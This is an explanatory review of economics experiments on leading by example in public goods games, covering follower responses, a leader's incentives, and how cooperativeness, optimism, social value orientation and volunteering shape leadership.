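# Which personal traits and what status make leaders effective in cooperation experiments

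## The contribution game and three measures of a leader's effect

Leading by example means acting first so that others can see and do the same. Economists study it with the public goods game, an experiment in which each person chooses how much to keep and how much to put into a project that benefits everyone in the group. In the version with a leader, one player contributes first, and the others (the followers) see the amount before they choose. The leader has no power to command the followers and can influence them only by example.

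Eichenseer (2019), in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas*, dates this line of experiments to 2003. Most of them test whether groups do better with a leader than without one. A narrower question is which leaders help their groups most, and whether that depends on their character, their rank or the motives that followers see in them. It also comes up outside the laboratory, for instance when one AI company adopts a costly safety practice and its competitors decide whether to copy it.

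### Why keeping everything pays

Take four people with 20 tokens each. A token that a player keeps is worth one token to that player. A token that goes into the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, the contributor included. That 0.4 is the private return, written m: what a contributor gets back from each unit contributed, as a fraction of what keeping the unit would have paid. In words, the payoff formula is

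payoff = endowment − own contribution + m × (total contributions of the whole group)

If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32, so all four are better off. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three contributors get 24 each. A player who contributes all 20 while the other three keep theirs ends with 8, the worst possible result. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping the 20 than by contributing them.

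The same conflict exists whenever m is between 1/N and 1, where N is the number of players. A contribution loses money for the person who makes it if m is below 1, and makes money for the group as a whole if m is above 1/N.

### How followers reply

Letting one player go first changes nothing if everyone cares only about money. Each follower still loses 0.6 tokens for every token they contribute, so followers contribute nothing, and a leader who foresees this contributes nothing too.

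Real players mostly don't behave like that. Many are conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others contribute more. Experimenters measure this with the strategy method. Before learning what the leader gave, each follower states how much they would contribute in response to every amount the leader could give. The experimenter then carries out the response that matches the leader's actual choice for real money, so a careless entry can cost the follower something. This gives a full response curve for each follower, whereas ordinary play would give a single point. However, the method fixes followers' attention on the leader, while in a game of many rounds they also look at what the other followers did last time.

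Eichenseer reports schedules from 232 people who took part online. Nearly four in five were conditional cooperators: about 40% matched the contributions of others one for one, and another 39% gave more as others gave more, but at less than one for one. Some 19% gave nothing whatever the others did, and the remaining 3% gave everything regardless. The same people also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game in which each of two players either cooperates or doesn't. In that game, only 58% counted as conditional cooperators and 34% counted as selfish. One explanation Eichenseer offers is that some players found the public goods game confusing and looked cooperative by accident. If so, four in five is too high. Either way, a leader usually faces a mixed group, in which most followers will give more if the leader gives more and a few won't respond to the leader's contribution.

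### What "effective" can mean

People who call a leader effective may mean that the leader gives more than other leaders do, that followers give more in reply to the same gift, or that the group ends with a higher total and higher earnings. These are easy to run together, and they come apart quickly once there are numbers. Here are four invented leaders in the four-player game above, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4:

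| Leader | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Group total | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 16 | 3 | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 34 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 16 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

B gives far more than A, but B's group is no better off than A's because B's followers cut their contributions by exactly as much as B added. C gives the same as A, but C's followers give more. D is the only leader in the table whose followers match their leader token for token, but D's group still ends up the poorest because D gives so little.

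Each token contributed in this game raises the four players' combined earnings by 0.6 tokens, so total contributions and combined earnings always move together. Two groups can earn the same total but split it differently. A's group and B's group each earn 95 tokens, but B personally earns 6 fewer than A.

The result in row C could also be due to chance, if C happened to draw three followers who would have given 8 tokens to any leader. Experimenters can't tell from a single round whether C influenced the followers. They can find out by randomly assigning followers to leaders many times, or by asking the same followers how they would respond to different kinds of leader.

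Followers can "respond more" to an admired leader in two ways. Each might contribute two extra tokens whatever the leader contributes, or their contributions might rise more steeply with the leader's. Only the second raises the follower response, r, which is the increase in the followers' total contribution when the leader contributes one more unit. A fixed two extra tokens from each follower makes the group richer but gives the leader no additional reason to be generous.

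Cooperative people tend to give more when they lead, and followers tend to imitate high-status leaders more, but neither fact alone shows that the group gains.

Real experiments have produced leaders rather like B. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools data from earlier studies, lists the average contributions in each experiment. In an experiment by Rivas and Sutter, players without a leader contributed 40% of their endowment. Leaders whom the experimenters picked at random gave 47%, but their followers gave only 31%, so the group average fell to 35%. In Gächter and Renner's experiment, leaders gave 54% and players in leaderless groups gave 51%, but the average for groups with a leader was slightly lower, at 48%. With 12 to 14 groups in each condition, differences of this size may well be due to chance, but they are still a good reason not to take a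 leader's generosity as proof of success.

### When a selfish leader gains by contributing

Suppose a leader cares about nothing but money. Contributing one more token costs that token. The leader gets m back from the project on his or her own contribution. The followers, seeing the larger gift, contribute r more tokens between them, and the leader gets m back on each of those as well. The change in the leader's earnings is therefore

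−1 + m + m × r

which is positive when

r > (1 − m) / m

With m = 2/3, the followers' total has to rise by more than 0.5 tokens for each token the leader adds, and with m = 0.75 by more than one third of a token. With m = 0.4, a very common choice in the laboratory, the threshold is 1.5 tokens, which is an average of only half a token for each of the three followers.

Eichenseer compares followers' average reply schedules from several strategy-method experiments with this break-even condition and finds that they meet it in some of them. In a two-player game run by Gächter and colleagues with m at 0.67, the replies fell short, so a leader did better by giving nothing. They also fell short in a four-player game run by Cartwright and Lovett with m at 0.4. When Cartwright and Lovett raised m to 0.8, contributing everything became a leader's most profitable choice. In an experiment by Frackenpohl,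 Hillenbrand and Kube, the average reply lay almost exactly on the break-even line.

So at ordinary values of m, a selfish leader has about even odds of gaining from leading by example, and has to decide before seeing any reply. The decision depends on the r that the leader expects. A selfish leader may contribute a lot if optimistic about r and nothing if pessimistic. Eisenkopf and Kölpin reach a related result in a model where players dislike unequal earnings. When the leader's move decides whether conditional cooperators join in, the choice to contribute depends on how many followers the leader expects to bring along and how much he or she would mind earning less than the free riders, but not on any guilt about earning more than others.

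### What an average leader achieves

To judge a particular kind of leader, we need to know what effect an ordinary one has. Eisenkopf and Kölpin obtained the individual decisions from 14 experiments in which the experimenters chose leaders at random and groups stayed together throughout. Eleven of the experiments also included groups without a leader. On average, players contributed 38% of their endowment in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one. In the groups with a leader, leaders contributed 60% and followers 48%. Having a leader raises contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the regression's controls.

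Some of that gain comes from the leader's own contribution. Leaders gave about 22 points more than players in leaderless groups, and followers gave about 10 points more. In a group of four, roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore comes from the leader and the rest from the followers. This split is rough because the two sets of averages don't cover quite the same experiments.

Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, also finds a significant overall benefit and reports that followers contribute on average about 79% of what the leader contributes. This is close to the ratio of 48 to 60, or 80%. An earlier version of the review, in Eichenseer's thesis, found a modest benefit of 0.38 standard deviations across nine experiments.

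The 79% is a ratio of averages, so it doesn't measure how followers respond to the leader. If followers gave that amount out of habit, whatever the leader gave, r would be zero. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that each follower gives about 0.7 tokens more when the leader gives one more. With three such followers, r would be about 2.1, which is above the 1.5 that a selfish leader needs at m = 0.4.

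That estimate is probably too high. It comes from games of 10 to 20 rounds in which leaders can also react to followers. A leader whose followers gave generously last round has reason to give more this round, and the regression counts the resulting match as following. The experimenters randomly assigned the role of leader but not the size of the gift. The strategy method avoids this problem, and it gave the less favorable result above. Estimates from repeated games also vary a good deal. Eichenseer cites values per follower of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 from three such games. The lowest comes from a four-player game by Dannenberg with m at 0.4, where it implies an r of 1.2, so the leader loses on every token given.

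It is also risky to compare r across experiments with different group sizes. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, each follower tracks the leader less closely as groups grow. But the estimates imply that the followers' combined response still rises, from about 1.5 in groups of three to about 2.7 in groups of six, because there are more followers. Eisenkopf and Kölpin warn that this evidence is thin, since most experiments use groups of three or four.

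Leaders earn less than their followers, which researchers in this field call the leader's curse. But Eichenseer's 2023 review finds that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group. The pooled averages fit this. With an endowment of 100, four players and m = 0.4, they imply earnings of about 133 for a follower, 122 for the leader and 123 for a player in a group without one, so nearly all of the benefit goes to the followers.

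The two reviews contain little about leaders' characteristics. Eisenkopf and Kölpin leave personal characteristics out by design. People who set an example in ordinary life differ from their peers in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from the person or from the act, and picking leaders at random isolates the act. Their averages therefore don't describe any particular kind of leader. Much variation remains that traits could explain. Leaders contributed 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, and the leader's contribution accounts for only about 40% of the variation in what followers gave.

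In the abstract of the 2023 review, Eichenseer singles out the rules of the game as influences on leadership, which works better when punishment or reward backs it up and worse when the role rotates frequently. The abstract's only finding about the people themselves is that few are willing to carry the burden of leading. In the thesis, Eichenseer compares three experiments in which groups contributed more under a volunteer than under a leader the experimenters had picked, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Volunteers may be more generous to begin with, or followers may think better of someone who chose to go first, and comparing group totals can't separate these explanations.

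## Cooperative and optimistic people as leaders

How much a leader gives depends directly on how willing the leader is to cooperate and how much cooperation the leader expects in return. These two traits are easy to confuse, because a selfish leader who expects others to be generous might contribute as much as a kind leader who expects nothing. In *Who Makes a Good Leader*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment that measures the two traits separately.

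### Sorting people by how they follow

The subjects were 102 students at the University of Nottingham, who played once, in pairs. Each player had five tokens. Keeping a token earned the player £1.50, while contributing it earned each player £1, so contributors got back two thirds of what they gave up. If both players kept everything, they earned £7.50 each, and if both contributed everything, they earned £10 each. If the leader contributed all five tokens and the follower contributed none, the leader earned £5 and the follower £12.50.

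Every subject made decisions as both leader and follower. As leaders they chose one amount, and as followers they used the strategy method, stating a reply to each amount the leader might choose. They also predicted their partner's replies, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so they earned less if their predictions were too optimistic.

A follower's reply is a clearer measure of character than a leader's contribution, which also depends on what the leader thinks the follower will do. The follower doesn't have to guess what the leader will do, because each entry in the schedule is a reply to a given contribution. Someone who contributes three tokens in reply to three tokens gives up £1.50 with nothing to gain. So Gächter and colleagues classified people by their replies as followers and then looked at how they behaved as leaders.

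About 46% were non-cooperators, who gave little or nothing whatever the leader gave. Another 22% were weak cooperators, who gave more when the leader gave more but didn't keep up. Some 26% were strong cooperators, who matched the leader or came close. The remaining 6% fitted none of these types. This sample was less cooperative than the online sample that Eichenseer describes, where only 19% gave nothing regardless of what others gave.

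When they led, non-cooperators contributed 12% of their endowment on average, while strong cooperators contributed 57%. The groups were small (roughly 47 and 27 people), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but a gap of 45 percentage points is very large for this literature.

### What the pair gains and what the leader loses

Since every subject had filled in a full schedule, Gächter and colleagues could calculate the result of pairing any leader with any follower. Their expected totals, shown below, therefore don't depend on which 51 pairs were formed by chance. The last column is the £15 that the pair would earn by keeping everything, plus 50 pence for each token contributed.

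| Type of leader | Share of subjects | Expected total contributed by the pair (out of 10 tokens) | Pair's combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperator | 46% | 0.92 | about £15.46 |
| Weak cooperator | 22% | 2.87 | about £16.44 |
| Strong cooperator | 26% | 3.89 | about £16.95 |

Pairs contribute the most under a strong cooperator, about four times as much as under a non-cooperator. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding a non-cooperator, since a weak cooperator already raises contributions about two thirds of the way from the lowest in the table to the highest. Even under the best leaders, pairs contribute less than 40% of what they could.

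Strong cooperators earn less as leaders than non-cooperators do. A leader earns £1.50 for each token kept plus £1 for each token in the project, including the follower's. Based on the pairing table, a strong cooperator who leads earns about £7.12 and a non-cooperator about £7.47, a difference of 35 or 36 pence. (The rounded shares of 57% and 12% give £7.12 and £7.52, so the difference is accurate to within a few pence.) The follower earns about £9.83 under a strong cooperator and £7.99 under a non-cooperator. The follower's gain of about £1.84 is more than the pair's total gain because the leader earns less.

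We can also roughly estimate the follower response, r, from these earnings. A strong cooperator gave about 2.2 tokens more than a non-cooperator, and the average follower gave about three quarters of a token more in response, so r was around one third. A selfish leader would give in this game only if r were above one half. Strong cooperators therefore gave many tokens at a loss of about 17 pence for each extra one.

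The loss is much worse for a cooperative leader whose follower does not cooperate. Suppose a strong cooperator, who gives 2.85 tokens when leading and matches exactly when following, is paired with a non-cooperator, who gives 0.6 when leading and nothing when following. Together they give 2.85 tokens if the strong cooperator leads, but only 1.2 if the non-cooperator does. The pair's total is therefore higher with the strong cooperator leading, but that person earns about £6.08 by leading and £7.80 by following, and so would have a good reason to refuse to lead.

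### How much of it is optimism

Strong cooperators predicted more generous replies than non-cooperators did, although all of them were predicting the behaviour of the same pool of students. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others are like oneself. Some projection is reasonable, because a student who knows only how he himself would react still has a sample of one. But two people who project in opposite directions can't both be right about the same group.

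In this game projection can change the leader's decision. A strong cooperator who assumes that the partner will match every token, as he would, pays £1.50 per token and expects £2 back. He expects to gain 50 pence a token, but at the average reply he loses 17 pence. A non-cooperator who projects in the same way expects the partner to contribute nothing, and so expects to lose 50 pence a token. Two people who cared only about money could therefore lead very differently if their beliefs differed this much.

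Gächter and colleagues used regressions to try to separate the influence of cooperativeness from that of optimism. In a regression on type alone, strong cooperators contribute 2.24 tokens more as leaders than non-cooperators do. The difference falls to 1.71 tokens between people who predicted similar replies. Optimism thus accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap, which suggests that cooperative people give more as leaders mainly because they are willing to.

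That quarter is uncertain because the coefficient on optimism is only weakly significant in two of the three models, so the data are also compatible with a much smaller effect. The estimate could be too low if students' predictions were a noisy record of what they believed, since the regression would then understate the effect of optimism and overstate that of cooperativeness. It could also be too high, because three types are a crude measure of cooperativeness. Strong cooperators differ among themselves, and if the most cooperative of them are also the most optimistic, some of the effect attributed to optimism is due to cooperativeness.

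The experimenters measured optimism but didn't change it, so this doesn't establish that expecting better replies makes people lead more generously. Testing that would take an experiment that changes people's expectations and measures the effect.

### Telling leaders the truth about followers

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma*, came close to doing so. In their simpler game, the leader either cooperated or refused. If the leader refused, both players got 10. If the leader cooperated, the follower could reciprocate, which gave each player 14, or exploit the leader, which gave the follower 17 and the leader 7. The 160 participants, students at Royal Holloway near London, each made both decisions once, first as follower and then as leader.

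Blanco and colleagues write the two decisions as a small model. Let b be the leader's estimate of the probability that the follower will reciprocate, f the satisfaction the leader gets from the act of cooperating itself, and s the satisfaction the same person would get from reciprocating as a follower. Then a person leads cooperatively when

7 + 7b + f > 10

and reciprocates as a follower when

14 + s > 17

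A leader with no interest in cooperation for its own sake (f = 0) cooperates only if b is above 3/7, or about 43%. People with a high s could be better leaders because they also have a high f, meaning the same preference drives both choices, or because they have a high b, meaning they expect others to be like themselves.

Most participants (72%) made the same choice as leader and as follower. Only 17% reciprocated as followers but refused to lead, which is the combination we would expect from some well-known theories in which people dislike unequal payoffs. These theories assume that people who hate being ahead, and so make good followers, also hate being behind. A leader risks ending up with 7 against the follower's 17, so the theories predict, if anything, that the most scrupulous followers will be the most reluctant leaders.

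One group of 60 people guessed, for money, how many of the nine others in the room had reciprocated. Those who went on to lead cooperatively guessed 6.2 on average, and those who refused guessed 2.7. The true average was about 4.8, so the cooperative leaders were too optimistic and the others too pessimistic. People who reciprocated as followers also guessed higher, as the false consensus effect would predict. Most people acted on their guesses. Fifty of the 60 made the choice that would earn them the most if their guess was right, and the other ten were all too cautious. In a regression that controls for the guess, a person's own choice as a follower adds almost nothing to the prediction of how that person will lead.

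On this evidence, belief explains nearly everything. But in another group of 60, Blanco and colleagues told people how many of the other nine were reciprocators before they decided whether to lead, so nobody had to guess it from their own behavior. If cooperative people led only because they were optimistic, their own choice as followers should no longer have predicted whether they led.

Among people who had received the same number, those who had reciprocated as followers were still somewhat more likely to lead cooperatively (p = 0.056, or 0.014 and 0.049 in two variants of the regression). The size of the effect is unclear because two accounts of the same model contradict each other. The regression implies an effect of about 26 percentage points for an average participant, but the discussion reports differences of three to seven points.

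This group also provides the missing test of optimism. Chance largely determined which nine people shared a session with a participant, so the announced number changed expectations in a way that had little to do with the participant's character. Each additional reciprocator made a participant about 15 percentage points more likely to lead cooperatively, so better expectations do cause people to lead. Blanco and colleagues cite a related experiment by Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker, who added a random amount to what the second player in a trust game returned and told only the first player about it. The resulting change in the first player's belief also changed that player's behaviour.

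People responded less than half as strongly to the announced number as the other group did to their own guesses. In pilot sessions, the number had no significant effect until the experimenters explained aloud, with examples, what it implied, so a statistic alone is apparently not enough to correct a leader's beliefs. A third group, who were asked and told nothing before they led, cooperated as leaders only 27.5% of the time, compared with 55% of those who had to guess and 57% of those who received the facts. Asking people to think about followers seems to have doubled the rate, though the comparison group had just 40 members. The Nottingham students also made paid predictions, so leaders who aren't asked to predict anything might give less than those students did.

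Gächter and colleagues see disposition as the larger influence on leading, whereas Blanco and colleagues see belief as the larger one. Differences in payoffs may explain much of this. At Royal Holloway, 54% of followers reciprocated, which is above the 43% that a selfish leader needs, so anyone with accurate beliefs had a financial reason to lead. At Nottingham, followers responded too weakly on average to repay the leader, so leaders who gave a lot must have had either mistaken beliefs or some other motive. Optimism should matter most where leading roughly breaks even, because a change in expectations can then change the decision. When leading clearly loses money, those who still lead will mostly be people willing to bear the loss.

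### A separate measure of disposition

A possible objection to both experiments is that they measure disposition and leadership in the same game. A student who misunderstands the payoffs as a follower will probably also misunderstand them as a leader, and this alone would make the two choices look alike. It therefore helps to measure disposition outside the game.

Social value orientation is how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money or points with a stranger. People who care about joint gains and equality are classed as pro-social, and the rest as pro-self. Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information on Own Social Value Orientation*, combined this measure with a public goods game in which one player led. Contributions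 were highest with a pro-social leader, which agrees with the Nottingham result and uses a measure of character that does not depend on how people play the game.

Cartwright and colleagues mainly tested whether people contribute differently when they know their own orientation. Some participants learned nothing about it, some learned only whether they were pro-social or pro-self, and some saw their place on a scale from very pro-social to very pro-self. The researchers reasoned that this information should change contributions if people cooperate to live up to a standard they have absorbed, but not if they cooperate because of what they think others will do and expect. They found no effect. An earlier version of the experiment appears in Chai's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Information on social value orientation and cooperation in public goods games*. The thesis's abstract also reports no effect,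 but its introduction reports a small but significant one. Either way, telling people that they are cooperative doesn't seem to be a way to produce many better leaders.

Earlier work reviewed by Chai also finds that pro-self people expect less cooperation from others than pro-social people do, so the link between disposition and optimism isn't limited to the Nottingham students. Chai adds that the differences between the types in behaviour and beliefs are statistically significant but not always large in economic terms. Researchers also haven't settled how stable the trait is. Some studies find that it shifts with age, experience, or the way the experimenter describes the situation.

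### Giving because people expect it of a leader

Kindness may not explain even three quarters of the Nottingham gap. People who give generously in front of a follower might just be doing what they think a leader should do. They could be just as useful to the group while they lead, but would be glad to give up the role.

Fernández-Duque and Hiscox (2022), in *Altruistic or Expected Leadership*, looked for leaders of this kind among 394 people in the United States and Mexico. Each of them divided some money between themselves and a fund for hungry children in East Africa, and so did a second person matched with them. The first person decided how much to give if the second person would see the gift before choosing, and how much to give if the second person would see it only afterwards. The second person saw the gift in both cases, so a wish to look good can't explain a difference between the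 two amounts. The first person also got nothing back from the second person's donation, so they didn't have the financial motive that a leader has in an ordinary public goods game.

Only 22% of people gave more when they could influence someone than when they couldn't, while 70% gave the same amount and 8% gave less. The average gift rose from 56% to 60% of the endowment. These figures understate the effect somewhat, because more than half of those who gave the same amount were already giving everything or nothing. Still, they suggest that few people become much more generous when they are in a position to lead. Those who give a lot as leaders are mostly people who would have given a lot anyway, which supports the dispositional reading of the Nottingham result.

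The participants then chose which of their two decisions would take effect with a probability of two thirds. Someone who gave more to inspire others should want the influential decision to count. Yet 58% of those who had given extra chose the decision that influenced nobody, as did 80% in the American sample, which had only 20 such people. At first sight, they seem to have given extra reluctantly and taken the chance to avoid doing so.

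Fernández-Duque and Hiscox think this first impression is misleading, because an altruist can also have a reason to back out. Some participants believed the second person would give less after seeing their gift than without seeing it, so they could best help the children by avoiding any influence. People who held this belief were more likely to back out. Among those who gave the same amount in both cases, people who thought their influence would raise donations were more likely to seek it. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox conclude that altruism explains leadership better than expectations do.

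Their own results give reason to be less sure. The p-values for backing out range from 0.024 to 0.052, depending on which other variables the regression includes, and those for seeking influence range from 0.001 to 0.061. One of the clearest results is that participants gave more extra when they thought that others expected more of influential givers. They thought that others would guess a gift of about 57% from people with influence and 37% from people without, a gap of 20 percentage points. The actual averages were 60% and 56%, a gap of only four points. Altruism probably plays the larger part in this experiment, but some people seem to give extra because they think the role requires it.

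Fernández-Duque and Hiscox also criticise how Gächter and colleagues interpret optimism. A selfish leader who expects a strong reply should give more if the reply is strong enough to repay the gift. For an altruist, it depends. A steeper reply makes each token more effective, which is a reason to give more, but it can also mean that the follower will contribute plenty anyway, which is a reason to give less. If the Nottingham leaders included both kinds, the two reactions would partly cancel out. That may be why the coefficient on optimism is so unsteady there, and a weak coefficient wouldn't prove that leaders ignored their expectations.

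### Whether followers respond to the person

These results don't show whether followers respond differently to a cooperative person, because the Nottingham followers saw only how much their leader gave and never learned the leader's type. A follower's schedule has one entry for a gift of three tokens, whether it comes from a strong cooperator or a non-cooperator. The pairing table therefore assumes that followers respond in the same way to everyone who gives the same amount. Strong cooperators are better leaders in that table only because they give more, and a non-cooperator persuaded or paid to give 2.85 tokens would have produced the same total.

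Followers outside the laboratory often know something about the leader, or think they do. In another experiment in Chai's thesis, followers could receive a message about the leader's social value orientation before they chose. Depending on the rules, leaders could lie about their type, leaders could only tell the truth or stay silent, or a computer decided whether to reveal it. Contributions were higher after a pro-social message than after a pro-self message or none. Followers reacted to the content of the message and paid little attention to whether the rules allowed the leader to lie. Most pro-self leaders who had the chance either claimed to be pro-social or hid their type. Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2024), in *Leadership in a social dilemma*, conclude that pro-social leaders tend to be the best, but that it can be enough for leaders to say they are pro-social. So a reputation for cooperativeness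 can raise contributions, at least in a single encounter where followers can't check it against the leader's later conduct.

The other big limitation is that the Nottingham students played once. Over many rounds, a leader can also affect what followers believe about one another. Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, compared repeated games with and without a leader and found that leaders strongly shaped followers' initial beliefs. A generous leader can also help in this way, because conditional cooperators who see a large first contribution expect more from the other followers and so give more themselves. The Nottingham experiment couldn't detect this effect because each two-player game had only one follower.

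The influence fades, however. According to the 2014 version of the paper, *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, followers in later rounds put more weight on what the other followers did in the past than on what the leader is doing now. A summary from the University of Nottingham says that leaders can hardly correct the resulting path and have a hard time restoring cooperation once it has broken down. This may partly explain why the leaders in that experiment didn't raise their groups' average contributions, and why Yu and Kocher (2020) count it among the studies with weak or non-significant effects of leadership.

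If that pattern is general, a cooperative leader helps most at the beginning, before followers have seen what the others do. An optimistic leader may also help most then, since optimism leads to a large opening contribution, but is likely to be disappointed afterward. If followers responded as they did at Nottingham, a strong cooperator who expected them to match every token would find after one round that they gave about a third as much. None of these experiments tracked how cooperative and uncooperative leaders respond to such a disappointment, so we don't know whether the cooperative ones keep giving or cut back to protect themselves.

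## Other personal characteristics and who volunteers to lead

A trait can make someone a better leader by changing what that person does or how followers respond to it. At Nottingham, cooperativeness worked only through what leaders did, because followers never learned their leader's type. A trait that followers can see, such as the leader's sex, can also affect their response, if they give more to one leader than to another who did the same. In that case, persuading or paying someone else to act the same way wouldn't help the group as much.

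### Who goes first when nobody has to

In *Voluntary leadership*, Arbak and Villeval (2013) let 141 students in Lyon decide whether to lead. They played a public goods game in groups of three, with 20 points each, m at 0.5 and new partners in each of 30 rounds. At the start of a round, anyone could volunteer to contribute first and name an amount. If several volunteered, the computer picked one at random and the others became followers. If nobody did, all three contributed at the same time.

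About a quarter of the players volunteered in a typical round, but the share fell from a third in the first ten rounds to a fifth in the last ten. With m at 0.5, leaders finish with more than the 20 points they started with only if the two followers together give more than the leader did. On average, the two followers together gave 1.25 times as much as the leader in the first ten rounds but only about three quarters as much after that. So people who still volunteered late in the game usually lost money by doing so.

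Arbak and Villeval measured generosity by letting the students donate part of a €6 attendance fee to charity before the game. In the sessions where donations stayed private, people who volunteered in more than 35% of rounds had donated 91 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for people who volunteered in fewer than 15%. In the regressions, this link appeared only among women, whose probability of volunteering rose by about six percentage points for each extra euro donated. Among people who donated nothing, men were about ten percentage points more likely to volunteer than women. Neither the link among women nor the gap between men and women was significant in the rounds where players could see each other's sex and whether each had donated more than average. Donations also didn't predict how much people gave once they had volunteered.

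A 60-question personality test added little to the explanation of who volunteered. People who were more open to new ideas volunteered slightly more often and agreeable people slightly less often, but both results are only weakly significant. Players' expectations of their partners mattered more. Players who could see that both partners had donated less than average volunteered six or seven percentage points less often, and those who did volunteer offered around five points less.

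Willingness to match others' contributions also predicts volunteering. *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders* (Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer, 2024) cites an experiment by Préget and colleagues as evidence that pro-social people are more inclined to lead by example. Forty students in Montpellier first stated how much they would contribute in response to others' contributions. They then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, where whoever contributed first became the leader. Conditional cooperators led in 32% of rounds and free riders in 16%. This is a little surprising, because conditional cooperators have good reason to wait to see what others contribute.

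At Montpellier, the free riders who did lead gave about as much as the conditional cooperators who led. At Nottingham, where everyone had to state a contribution as leader, non-cooperators gave far less than strong cooperators. The Montpellier groups stayed together, so even a selfish player could gain by starting generously and keeping the others contributing. The free riders there also chose when to lead, and may have led only when they expected to gain from it. It is hard to conclude more from only ten groups.

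### Taking the initiative unprompted

Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010), in *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, looked for people who lead when nobody has suggested it. The students in Lyon and Montpellier, by contrast, knew that someone could go first, and it was obvious what a good example would be. In Konstanz, 96 students in groups of eight played 30 rounds of a number-choosing game rather than a public goods game. In each round the computer paired them at random, and each chose a number from 2 to 100. The player with the lower number earned that many points and the other earned nothing. If they tied, each earned half that number. Everyone then saw all eight numbers in the group.

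Players profit by choosing a number just below everyone else's, so in most groups the numbers fell, along with earnings. Then someone would jump to a very high number, often 100. That player would almost certainly earn nothing that round, but the jump showed the others that they could all earn more at higher numbers. Many followed, and the undercutting began again from the higher numbers. Bruttel and Fischbacher classed 39 people as leaders, including 16 who were the first in their group to make such a jump.

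These first leaders earned 524 points on average, compared with 643 for people who never led. They had also been more generous in a separate task, which included three choices between an equal split and a larger total that left the chooser with less than the other person. First leaders chose the larger total almost twice on average, while other players chose it less than once. The difference between first leaders and non-leaders is significant (p = 0.019), as is a similar difference in a choice where being generous cost nothing (p = 0.031).

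Attitude to risk made no difference to who volunteered to lead. Bruttel and Fischbacher measured it with a series of lotteries, in which first leaders made 5.3 safe choices on average and non-leaders 5.5. This is unexpected, since a leader takes a chance on whether anyone will follow. Their explanation is that a lottery tests how people treat known odds, while leading depends on predicting how others will behave.

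Leaders did somewhat better on a cognitive reflection test, which has three short questions where the intuitive answer is wrong. The overall difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.077) and comes mostly from women. Men made up 75% of the first leaders and 37% of the non-leaders, but sex no longer predicted leading significantly once the regression included test scores. Part of the skill in this game was working out that a jump could help. Cognitive skill may matter less in an ordinary public goods game, where anyone can see that a large contribution sets a good example.

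Unlike the strong cooperators at Nottingham, these leaders didn't expect too much of their followers. They predicted the group's response to within about four points on the scale of 2 to 100, and erred slightly on the low side. But they underestimated the chance that someone else would lead in the same round, so some may have led because they thought nobody else would. They also seem to have liked being noticed. Players could pay ten points to show their seat number beside their choice, and leaders did this in about 16% of the rounds they led, while non-leaders did it in less than 1%. Some may have paid to make their signal more conspicuous, but showing the number had no significant effect on followers.

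The 2010 paper finds no link between leading and any personality measure. The published version, Bruttel and Fischbacher (2013), *Taking the initiative. What characterizes leaders?*, reports that leaders were more patient and believed more strongly that their own actions determine what happens to them (a more internal locus of control). The locus of control result seems fragile because it did not appear in the earlier version. The 2010 paper compares about a dozen traits using 12 independent groups, with no correction for testing so many. However, the 2013 paper also finds that people who led in the game more often take the initiative in real life, so the game probably measures something that lasts beyond the laboratory.

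Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit) and training in economics might make people more calculating about whether leading benefits them. The experiments in Lyon and Konstanz tested neither.

### Whether followers respond more to volunteers

To find out whether followers respond more to someone who chose to lead, Arbak and Villeval had some students play ten rounds in which the computer picked the leader from the whole group. Here are their average results in points:

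| Situation | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer leads | 11.97 | 5.52 | 19.46 | 25.79 |
| The computer picks the leader | 9.65 | 5.03 | 20.06 | 24.69 |
| Nobody volunteers | – | 1.84 | – | 20.79 |

Leaders who volunteered gave more than leaders picked by the computer, although the difference isn't significant in the regressions. The volunteers' followers gave slightly more in total but followed the leader's contribution less closely, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.59 under computer-picked leaders. After controlling for the leader's contribution, followers gave more when the computer had picked the leader.

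Arbak and Villeval think this is mostly due to sorting. When generous people volunteer to lead, the remaining followers are less generous than when the computer picks the leader and some of those generous people end up as followers. Their evidence is that people who volunteered and lost the random draw gave about 10 points as followers, while people who hadn't volunteered gave about 3. However, the difference remains in their regressions, which control for how often each follower volunteered in other rounds. That measure has only three levels, so sorting could still explain the remaining difference. Followers may also respond less to volunteers, but the data give no sign that they respond more.

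Volunteers who lost the draw could change the contributions they had named as possible leaders, and their changes give some evidence of why they volunteered. Men cut their contributions by 27% on average, while women raised theirs by 15%. When the actual leader gave more than a woman had offered, she usually raised her contribution in response, whereas men in the same position made a small cut. Arbak and Villeval suggest that some of the men wanted the prestige of leading. But a man who volunteered to encourage others to contribute would also cut back once he couldn't influence them, so the result fits either motive. Either way, these men resemble the people in Fernández-Duque and Hiscox's experiment who gave extra only when someone would see the gift before choosing.

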